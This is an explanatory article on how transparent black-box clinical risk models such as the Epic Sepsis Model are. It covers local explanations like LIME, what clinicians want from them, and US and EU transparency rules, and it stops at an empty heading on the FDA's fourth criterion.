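# Transparency of black-box clinical prediction models and local explanations such as LIME

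## What is a black-box clinical prediction model?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses data about a patient to estimate the chance of an outcome. Diagnostic models estimate whether the patient has a disease now, while prognostic models estimate whether something will happen later, such as a stroke, a return to hospital or death. The model's output for a patient is called a risk score and is often a probability, though some models give points or a figure between 0 and 100. Doctors have used risk scores for decades, and many of the older ones are simple enough to work out on paper. Newer ones often come from machine learning, in which a program fits a model to the records of past patients. The resulting model may combine thousands of inputs in ways that nobody can trace. A model is a black box if people cannot follow how it gets from inputs to score, either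 because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

Most US hospitals now use prediction models, and clinicians who receive scores from a black box have to decide how much to rely on them. One proposal is to attach a local explanation to each score, an account of why the model gave that patient that score. LIME, introduced in 2016, is among the best-known methods for this. Researchers disagree about whether such explanations match what the models do and whether they help clinicians make decisions.

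### From a patient's record to a decision

The inputs to a model are its features, which medical statisticians usually call predictors. Examples include age, the latest blood pressure reading and the number of times a diagnosis code appears in the past year. Hospital models take most of their features from the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of a patient's diagnoses, procedures, drugs, tests and visits. To build a model, developers gather the records of patients whose outcomes they already know and adjust the model until its scores fit those outcomes closely. Then they test it on other patients. In *Developing clinical prediction models*, Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) advise developers to define the patients, the outcome, the setting, the user and the decision the score will inform before they start. Developers often neglect the setting. Efthimiou and colleagues cite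 a review in which 44 of 75 models for multiple sclerosis needed data that ordinary clinics and hospitals were unlikely to collect.

According to Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a model's score usually informs decisions about whether to refer a patient for more tests, monitor a condition or start a treatment. Some models only supply a probability and leave the decision to the clinician. Others also recommend a test or treatment when the score reaches a cut-off, called a decision threshold. The review *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* uses Reilly and Evans's terms for these two kinds of model, assistive and directive respectively.

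Epic Systems, a maker of EHR software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the hospitals studied in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the software computed a score from 0 to 100 for every patient every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high enough. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A woman with a high score is referred to a cancer centre or, if she is already at one, has more extensive surgery. CHA₂DS₂-VASc predicts stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and doctors use it when deciding whether to prescribe drugs against blood clots.

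Choosing the threshold requires a judgement about harms. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a 10% threshold for ADNEX means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every cancer that receives the right operation. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%.

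### A score that a person can read

CHA₂DS₂-VASc is an additive point score with seven items: heart failure, high blood pressure, age, diabetes, an earlier stroke, blood vessel disease, and sex. The doctor adds one point for each item that applies, or two for an earlier stroke or an age of 75 or more. The study protocol *Developing and validating a clinical prediction model*, whose authors helped develop the score, attributes its wide use to simplicity, accuracy and free availability.

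Many point scores are rounded versions of a logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital wants to predict whether a patient who is going home will be back within 30 days. Its model has three features:

log-odds = −3.0 + 0.3 × (decades of age above 60) + 0.5 × (admissions in the past year) + 0.8 × (1 if haemoglobin is low, 0 if not)

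The odds are the probability *p* divided by 1 − *p*, and the log-odds *L* are the natural logarithm of the odds. To get back to a probability, the model computes *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*)). For an 80-year-old with two admissions in the past year and low haemoglobin, the sum looks like this:

| Part of the sum | Patient's value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | – | −3.0 |
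| Decades above 60 | 2 | 0.3 | +0.6 |
| Admissions in the past year | 2 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Low haemoglobin | 1 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Total log-odds | | | −0.6 |

Log-odds of −0.6 correspond to a risk of 35%. The two admissions contributed most. If the clinician learns that the haemoglobin result was a laboratory error, she can subtract the 0.8 by hand and get a risk of 20%. Low haemoglobin adds 0.8 to the log-odds of every patient who has it, but its effect on the probability varies. In a 60-year-old with no admissions, it raises the risk from 5% to 10%.

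A deep network starts from the same operation and repeats it many times. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The units in the next layer do the same with the outputs of the first, and so on until a final unit gives the score. With 10,000 features and 500 units, the first layer alone has five million weights, which would take a person 58 days to read at one per second without stopping.

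Even then the reader would not have found the contribution of low haemoglobin, because no single weight in the network gives it, as 0.8 does in the small model. One unit might add the number of admissions to twice the haemoglobin indicator, subtract 3, and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Low haemoglobin then adds nothing to the output for a patient with no admissions, 1 for a patient with two, and 2 for a patient with four, so its contribution depends on the rest of the record. For the patient with two admissions, the output would be zero if either fact were missing, which leaves no obvious way to divide the credit between them. A deep network feeds hundreds of such outputs into hundreds of further units, then repeats the process with the outputs of those units.

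Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a linear model with very many features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Readable weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

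### Complexity and secrecy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term "black box" both to a function too complicated for any human to understand and to a function that is proprietary. The two kinds need different remedies. For example, the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was a penalized logistic regression, which has the same form as the three-feature example and is fitted in a way that keeps the weights small. Its inputs include demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. People can understand a formula of that form, at least if it is short. The model was a black box because Epic kept it proprietary, and publishing the weights would have removed much of the difficulty.

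Epic's second version, from 2022, is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. It is also proprietary, but publishing it would help much less than publishing the first version, because readers would see a large collection of trees whose outputs are meaningful only when added together. A deep network likewise remains a black box even if a research group releases every weight. Wong and colleagues report figures from Epic showing that, by August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still had the first.

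Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), adds technical illiteracy as a separate source of opacity. A nurse who doesn't know what log-odds are may not understand a logistic regression that a statistician can read easily, so whether a model is understandable depends partly on who is reading it.

### How to tell whether a model predicts well

A hospital can test a black-box model by comparing its scores with what happened to the patients, without knowing how the model produces those scores. Four measures of this kind recur in the literature on explanations.

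Precision and recall describe a model at one threshold. Van Calster and colleagues applied ADNEX to 894 women with ovarian tumours, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At a 10% threshold, 578 women counted as high risk, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one. Of the 316 women below the threshold, 20 had a malignant tumour.

- Precision is the share of high-risk patients who have the outcome: 414 of 578, or 72%. Medical papers usually call it positive predictive value.
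- Recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model counts as high risk: 414 of 434, or 95%. Its medical name is sensitivity.

Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the relative harms of missed cancers and unnecessary operations. Compared with extensive surgery for all 894 women, using the model would spare 296 women with benign tumours that surgery but miss 20 cancers. If one missed cancer is as harmful as nine unnecessary operations, the 20 missed cancers are equivalent to 180 unnecessary operations, fewer than the 296 avoided, so using the model is the better option.

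The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91.

A model can have a good AUROC but poor precision when the outcome is rare. Wong and colleagues tested the second Epic model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. At thresholds that detected 60% of sepsis cases, precision was only 13% to 26%. Precision was lowest at the University of Michigan, where about 41 of every 1,000 encounters in the analysis involved sepsis. The model flagged 25 of those 41, but it also flagged 17% of the other 959, producing 163 false alarms. The threshold needed to detect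 60% of cases also differed between sites. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

Such tests can also contradict a vendor's claims. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies of the first Epic model and found an AUROC of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The outside researchers could establish this without knowing the model's weights, but they could not tell from the result why the model did worse.

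Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a score of 20%, about 20% should have the outcome. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then come near the 10% threshold. The real ADNEX also underestimated risk, though less severely. It predicted about 353 cancers among the 894 women, and there were 434. Such an error matters more than the ranking to a clinician weighing a predicted risk of 8% against the risks of an operation.

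### Three things called transparency

People who ask for a transparent model may be asking for documentation, for a model they can follow, or for an explanation of one prediction.

Documentation is a set of published facts about the purpose, training data, tests and limits of the model as a whole. The TRIPOD+AI statement is a 27-item checklist for reporting these facts. Collins and colleagues updated the earlier checklist partly because machine learning seldom produces a simple equation to print, and because some studies leave it unclear even which features the model uses. In *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the British regulator MHRA and its US and Canadian counterparts also ask for clear communication of a device's intended use, development and performance, and of its logic only "when available".

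A model passes Lipton's strict test of interpretability if a person can take its inputs and weights and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton doesn't define "reasonable", so researchers who apply the test have to set their own limit. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of decision trees. Lipton also describes a weaker standard, under which each input and weight has its own meaning even if nobody can keep the whole model in mind.

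A local explanation accounts for a single patient's score. For the three-feature model, the table above already provides one. For a black box, developers use a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training without changing the model. LIME and SHAP, the two methods that appear most often in this field, both estimate how much each feature contributed to the score.

Mesinovic and Zhu (2026), in *Clinical XAI*, reviewed 97 studies from 2019 to 2024 and found that SHAP, applied to models built from many decision trees, was the most popular choice for tabular EHR data.

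A model can have any of these without the others. A deep network with a complete TRIPOD+AI report is well documented but still impossible to follow. A statistician could follow the form of the first Epic model, but outsiders didn't have the formula. A hospital could print three reasons beside every sepsis alert without telling its staff which patients' data the developers had used for training.

Rudin also cautions that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works. If low haemoglobin tops the list of reasons for a high risk score, the clinician learns that it raised the score. Whether a transfusion would lower the patient's risk is a separate medical question, and the data used to build the model may not be enough to answer it.

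## Why do clinicians ask for insight into risk scores?

Clinicians who ask for insight into a risk score may want quite different things from it. Five needs recur in interviews and surveys:

- to check the score against what they know of the patient
- to notice when the model is wrong, or faces a kind of patient it cannot handle
- to decide what to do next
- to justify the decision to patients and colleagues, and to answer for it afterwards
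- to judge whether the tool deserves use at all

A list of the features behind one patient's score may help a doctor check that score, but it does not show whether the tool is worth having for a hospital. Most of the evidence on what clinicians want comes from interview studies with 10 to 27 participants each. Some participants had used a tool for months, while others had only seen a mock-up.

### Checking a score against the patient

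In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) asked six intensive care clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto to imagine an alarm warning that a patient's heart may stop within minutes, when they had suspected nothing of the kind. Four emergency clinicians considered a patient who looked well but had a high risk score. The clinicians wanted to know which features had driven the score, especially if it contradicted their own judgement. With that information, a doctor can act on an alarm caused by a fall in blood pressure she had overlooked, or dismiss one caused by a loose sensor.

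The ten clinicians also wanted to see which change in the patient's condition had led to the prediction. They were less interested in examples of similar past patients, which they thought might help with a diagnosis but not in an emergency department or intensive care unit, where nobody has time to study them. The tools were hypothetical, and most of the clinicians already knew machine learning well enough to follow or take part in research on it, so their views may not represent those of the average clinician.

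Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 staff members at an HIV clinic in South Carolina a prototype that displayed the risk that treatment would stop controlling the virus, with a LIME explanation of the score. One participant would open the explanation only if the score clashed with her own impression of the patient. Others wanted to check the inputs, because a record of drug use marked "2022", for example, might be an older entry that someone had copied forward.

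Such a check has limits, because the clinician often has information that the model lacks. Participants in the HIV study judged risk partly by whether a patient had housing, money and a supportive family, and one doubted that laboratory data alone could match that judgement.

### When the model is wrong or out of its depth

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a deep learning model called Sepsis Watch estimates which emergency patients will develop sepsis within four hours. Specially trained nurses watch the scores on a tablet and telephone the emergency doctor about high-risk patients. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed seven of the doctors and eight of the nurses. One doctor had noticed that many false alarms concerned patients with a flare-up of chronic lung disease. A doctor who knows this can treat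 alerts for such patients with more caution.

Sepsis Watch gave no reasons for its scores, so the doctors worked out its weaknesses from experience. One had concluded that it gave too much weight to blood cultures, which doctors order when they suspect an infection. Whenever he ordered one, he said, he got a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later that added nothing to what he already suspected.

Clinicians in Toronto would accept a less accurate model if they knew why it fell short, for instance because it lacked part of a patient's history. They also asked for a measure of certainty beside each prediction. Clinicians at a Danish online mental health clinic found such a measure important in deciding whether to trust a model, according to *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*.

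A doctor can discover a false alarm by seeing the patient. Some errors are harder to find because the scores match the patients' outcomes, as in a mid-1990s pneumonia project.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and it was a strong candidate for a clinical trial. The researchers were also testing a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

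The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the researchers asked them about the rule, they thought it over and said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals then treated them as high-risk patients and often sent them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. The rule described the records correctly, but a hospital that followed it might have sent home patients like those who had survived because of intensive care.

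The model had learned one probability, and the admission decision required another:

- what the records show: P(death | the patient's features, the care such patients usually receive)
- what the decision requires: P(death | the patient's features, treatment at home)

An invented example shows why accuracy figures did not expose the difference. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, 25% would die at home, and 11% of all other patients die. A model trained on these records gives the asthma patients a score of about 5%. The researchers then test it on other patients from the same hospitals, where asthma patients still go to intensive care and 5% of them die. The model is perfectly calibrated for this group, and its AUROC is higher because it correctly ranks these patients below the rest. If a doctor raises their score to 25%, the figure that matters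 for the decision, calibration and AUROC both get worse.

The researchers decided against the neural network. They had not found the asthma pattern in it directly, but they were confident it was there because the rule-based method had learned it from the same data. They knew ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns they could not see. For example, if hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have scored them as low-risk too. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but a person can correct its asthma weight by hand.

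Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up separate contributions from each feature and some pairs of features, and displays each one as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again. The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the project had missed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care, but they wanted further investigation before changing the model.

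Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on how the score is used. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under normal care should keep it. That is a good reason for the people who deploy a model to know what it has learned. The case is weaker support for explaining each prediction separately, because the researchers found the problem in a second, readable model of the same data, and doctors then supplied the medical reasoning. A list of reasons beside one patient's score could have revealed the problem, but only if it accurately showed asthma lowering the risk and its reader considered how earlier patients had been treated.

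An ordinary accuracy figure can conceal such a pattern, but testers can sometimes find it without looking inside the model, by limiting the test to data available when clinicians have to decide. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, describes such a test of the Epic Sepsis Model. The reported rate at which the model identified high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The commentary concludes that the model had learned to recognise clinicians' suspicion, much as the doctor at Duke believed of Sepsis Watch.

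### Deciding what to do next

Many clinicians in the HIV study felt they could already tell which patients were at risk. "I need something to intervene on," one told Wu and colleagues, adding that a viral load test showed the risk well enough. Participants hoped an explanation would help them choose an intervention. One would deal with transport first if a lack of it accounted for half of a patient's risk. Another imagined a score that attributed 15 percentage points to homelessness, which would prompt them to ask a social worker about housing.

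This reading treats the reasons for a score as causes of the outcome. Homelessness may well cause patients to miss their medicine, but LIME's output cannot establish that because, as Rudin points out, it describes the model. In a second part of their study, Caruana and colleagues predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, and the six features that contributed most were all drugs, including chemotherapy and steroids. A doctor would not conclude that withholding the drugs would keep this patient out of hospital. It took medical knowledge to see that the large doses suggested a cancer that was responding poorly to treatment.

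Clinicians also distinguish between reasons that are correct and reasons they can use. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues report interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. A senior nurse said everyone knows a long stay brings complications, so naming length of stay as a reason adds little. Trends in breathing or blood pressure show staff what to examine. Tonekaboni and colleagues make the same point about age, which is not a useful reason if the next step is the same at every age.

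Clinicians sometimes lack instructions for acting on a risk score. Singapore General Hospital has used a model called CARES-ML since 2023 to predict, before an operation, whether a patient will die within 30 days or need more than 24 hours of intensive care. *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm* (Thai, 2026) reports on 27 interviews with nurses and other clinicians who had used it. They thought it was promising for ambiguous cases but added little in routine ones. The hospital had not made clear what they should do in response to a given score, and they saw using the model as a procedure to complete.

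Mingels (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, found a similar priority in 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use a system's output in their daily work and how to act on it. The experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. Developers who decide alone what to disclose may therefore produce a thorough technical description that doesn't explain how to use the output in practice.

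### Answering for the decision

When a Sepsis Watch nurse called about a high-risk patient, the emergency doctor sometimes asked why the patient was high-risk when he or she did not look septic. The nurse could not answer, because she saw the same coloured card on the screen that the doctor would have seen, and the model provided no explanation. Some doctors also feared a malpractice suit if they decided against treatment after such a call and the patient then developed sepsis.

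The clinicians in Toronto saw explainability mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, so they wanted reasons that matched accepted medical evidence. If a patient asks why she has to stay in hospital, "The computer gave you 80%" is a poor answer, but she and the next doctor on duty can discuss a rising heart rate and a worsening blood test.

An explanation of this kind does not settle who is responsible, and it cannot replace legal or organisational support. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians from several specialties for *Clinicians' Voice*, and some worried about taking responsibility for a decision even if they trusted the AI. In the interviews that Mingels analysed, clinicians largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, yet reported little such support for dealing with a system's errors.

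The reasons shown with a risk score can also sway an argument between colleagues, even if those reasons are poor. A junior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that such tools become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition. A wrong score with plausible reasons could therefore prevail over a correct clinical impression.

### Deciding whether to use the tool at all

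An emergency doctor who had used a sepsis tool called TREWS wanted to know which patients its developers had built and tested it on. He would then ask "whether that group looks like the patients that I'm treating." To answer this, he would need documentation rather than an explanation of one alert. Röber and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI for prostate cancer in which pathologists also asked about the training data and how cautious the tool was.

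The doctor was one of 20 TREWS users, 13 doctors and 7 nurses, whom Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. All 20 worked at a community hospital in the northeastern United States and had used the tool for at least six months. None fully understood its machine learning, and some wrongly assumed that it compared measurements with fixed thresholds. The users said that knowing the logic of an individual alert would not change their decisions. They had come to trust TREWS by watching it work, hearing recommendations from colleagues and department heads, and learning how its developers had tested it.

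TREWS did explain its alerts, by listing the patient's measurements beside each one and starring the most important. To choose which ones to star, the software replaced each value in turn with the average for all patients and calculated how much the predicted risk changed. This is a simple form of perturbation, which means changing a model's inputs to see how its output changes. The clinicians rarely had time to explore such features.

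Thai reports that users in Singapore also trusted CARES-ML less because they had little evidence that it improved patients' outcomes, and because they could not see what went into the model. Explaining each score would help users see the inputs, but evidence on outcomes could come only from a study of patients.

### Where the studies disagree

The TREWS interviews are hard to reconcile with a survey of 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, reported by Darla, Miltz and colleagues in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026). All 57 rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding an AI system's outputs increases their trust.

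Part of the difference may come from the method. Few people will say in a survey that transparency is unimportant, and calling it important takes no effort, but a TREWS user with several patients waiting has to take time to read an explanation. Darla and colleagues used mock alerts and hypothetical scenarios, and 35 of their 57 respondents had never used AI in clinical practice. Respondents also gave high importance (91%) to a tool that does not disrupt their work.

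People may also have meant different things by "transparency". Darla and colleagues asked 11 clinicians to compare mock alerts that recommended one intravenous fluid over another. Seven preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the study behind the recommendation. That explanation covered the evidence for the treatment, not how an algorithm had calculated something about the patient. The alerts differed in several ways at once, so the preference is only suggestive.

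Experience with a real tool does not account for everything, however, because the clinicians in Singapore had used theirs in practice and still objected to its opaque inputs. TREWS users could see which measurements the model included. They could also check an alert at the bedside, because the developers had delayed alerts until a patient showed signs of organ dysfunction. CARES-ML, by contrast, predicts complications before an operation, and Sepsis Watch often flagged patients who still looked well, which made clinicians at Duke uneasy. Clinicians may ask more of a model when they can see little in the patient to check it against. TREWS users said that, to act before symptoms appeared, they would want evidence from a clinical trial or personal experience of dismissing an alert that later proved right.

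The need for explanations may also change with time and seniority. Rahman and colleagues conclude from their interviews that explanations matter most when a tool is new, when a case is complex and when the clinician is inexperienced. Later, a record of accurate predictions matters more. The Toronto clinicians similarly said in 2019 that their continued use of a tool would depend on its being repeatedly right about their own patients.

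Six of the 14 Australian participants indicated they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. When two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert, most were not troubled as long as the alert was correct. However, Rahman and colleagues had chosen only correct alerts for this exercise. At the bedside, a clinician does not yet know whether an alert is correct and might want the explanation to help her find out. One senior doctor said that information without context could make him less certain.

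None of these interviews or surveys measured whether explanations led to better decisions. They record what clinicians want or believe would help them, and many participants volunteered because the subject interested them. Greater trust benefits patients only if the model is reliable. In the Emory survey, the share of respondents who considered overreliance on AI a risk to patients was also 79%. Röber and colleagues cite two experiments in which explanations did not help people recognise incorrect predictions. If sensible-looking reasons made a doctor more confident in a wrong score, she would still report that the explanation had increased her trust.

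## What transparency do regulators require?

Most US and EU rules on clinical prediction models concern documentation. Few require anyone to explain an individual patient's score, and none prescribes LIME or any other method for doing so. The rules differ in who must disclose information and who receives it. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Who discloses | To whom | What | Status |
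|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Researchers who publish a model | Readers of the study | Documentation | Voluntary guideline |
| US "source attributes" | Makers of certified record software | Users of the software | Documentation | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Makers of high-risk systems | Hospitals and their staff | Documentation, and means of interpreting the output | Applies to medical devices from August 2027 at the earliest |
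| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | The person affected | Explanation of one decision | Leaves out most medical devices |
| EU data protection law, Article 15 | The organisation responsible for an automated decision | The person affected | Explanation of one decision | In force |
| FDA's fourth criterion | Makers who want exemption from device regulation | Clinicians | Documentation and patient-specific information | In force |

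### Published studies

TRIPOD+AI, by Collins and colleagues, is a checklist for researchers publishing a study of a prediction model. They report where the data came from, how they measured the features, how they handled missing values and how well the model performed. They also state how other people can obtain predictions for new patients, for instance from a formula or code, and whether any of it is proprietary. No item covers the reasons for an individual patient's score.

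The checklist is a professional standard without legal force. A journal can require authors to complete it, but a company that sells a model without publishing a study does not have to. Good reporting may let readers see that developers tested their model on patients from only one hospital, but it does not make the model good.

### The 31 source attributes

For commercial tools, the closest American equivalent has been HTI-1, a rule about electronic health record (EHR) software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, issued it in December 2023. The rule required makers of ONC-certified software to supply facts called source attributes about any predictive tool they included. The deadline was 31 December 2024, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Certification is voluntary,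 but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

ONC defined a predictive tool broadly, as technology that derives relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis (reproduced in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The definition includes both short logistic regressions and deep networks. Makers did not have to offer such tools, but those who did had to document them.

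The 31 attributes included who had developed and funded the tool, its intended use, the uses for which it was unsuitable, the training and test data, and whether the model used patients' demographic data. Others covered validation, performance and maintenance plans. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. An emergency doctor who wondered, as one TREWS user did, whether a tool's developers had tested it on patients like his own could have looked there for the answer. He could not have learned there why the tool had flagged a particular patient, because none of the attributes concerned individual scores. Developers also did not have to publish a model's weights.

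ONC at first encouraged clinicians to use this information. Its leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) advised them to tell hospital leaders and software makers, "Show me the source attributes!"

### Why the US government removed them

In December 2025 ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would drop the source attributes. It would also have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still drops the source attributes. It also ends software makers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools and to keep the information up to date, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC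 Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

The general reasons appear at the start of the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). ONC wants to reduce the burden on software makers, promote innovation and bring more competitors into the market, which it expects to give hospitals and doctors more choice. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the reasons for dropping the attributes in particular:

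- Clinicians rarely opened the information while caring for patients.
- The cost of compliance discouraged investment.
- The safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

Reed Smith notes that, at the proposal stage, ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers all the criteria the rule removes or revises and does not show what the attributes cost.

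Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the main readers of such information are the hospital staff who buy tools, govern their use and check their safety. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but did not change its decision.

The commenters have a good point. A hospital needs to read about a model's training data before it buys the model and again when the maker updates it, not every time the model produces a score. The attributes could therefore be useful even if clinicians seldom opened them at the bedside, which is plausible because TREWS users rarely had time even for the explanations attached to their alerts. The lack of proven benefit is also weak evidence for abolishing the attributes, because they had been compulsory for less than a year when ONC proposed to do so.

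HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Nonalgorithmic also gives 28 December as the date for the source attributes, consistent with ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, which had tied the change in decision support to the rule's general effective date. After that, a hospital that wants the same information will have to ask for it, preferably in the purchase contract. A small hospital may have less bargaining power than a large hospital group and may have to accept what the vendor offers.

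### European rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main transparency duties on the makers of high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the device before it is sold. European device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, which makes many commercial risk scores high-risk.

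Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. The maker must give them instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients and the data used to develop it. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the system's output, but only "where applicable". A maker could therefore argue that it need not give reasons for each score if the hospital can interpret the scores in another way, for example from calibration results.

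Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid to reading an output, but doesn't specify which tools or how accurate they must be.

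The maker of a hospital risk score does not yet have to comply with these duties. Under the original timetable, they apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on the new date in May 2026.

Article 86 comes closer to a right to a local explanation. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the article covers only the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public health services. Medical devices are high-risk under a different annex, so a patient with a high mortality score from an ordinary hospital model would usually have no claim under Article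 86.

A patient might turn to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it.

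The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have led to a different result. A hospital could tell a patient, for example, that her score would have been 12% instead of 30% without last year's two admissions, which is an explanation by perturbation. Because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", a list of plausible reasons from a post hoc method would not meet the Court's test if it misdescribed the model. A company that objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets cannot simply refuse to give one. It has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

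The ruling probably applies to few medical decisions, because it covers only those that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A doctor who considers a risk score together with her own examination of the patient makes the decision herself. In an earlier case, however, the Court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision because lenders relied heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a risk score if hospital staff refuse treatment to every patient who scores above a cut-off.

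### The FDA's fourth criterion

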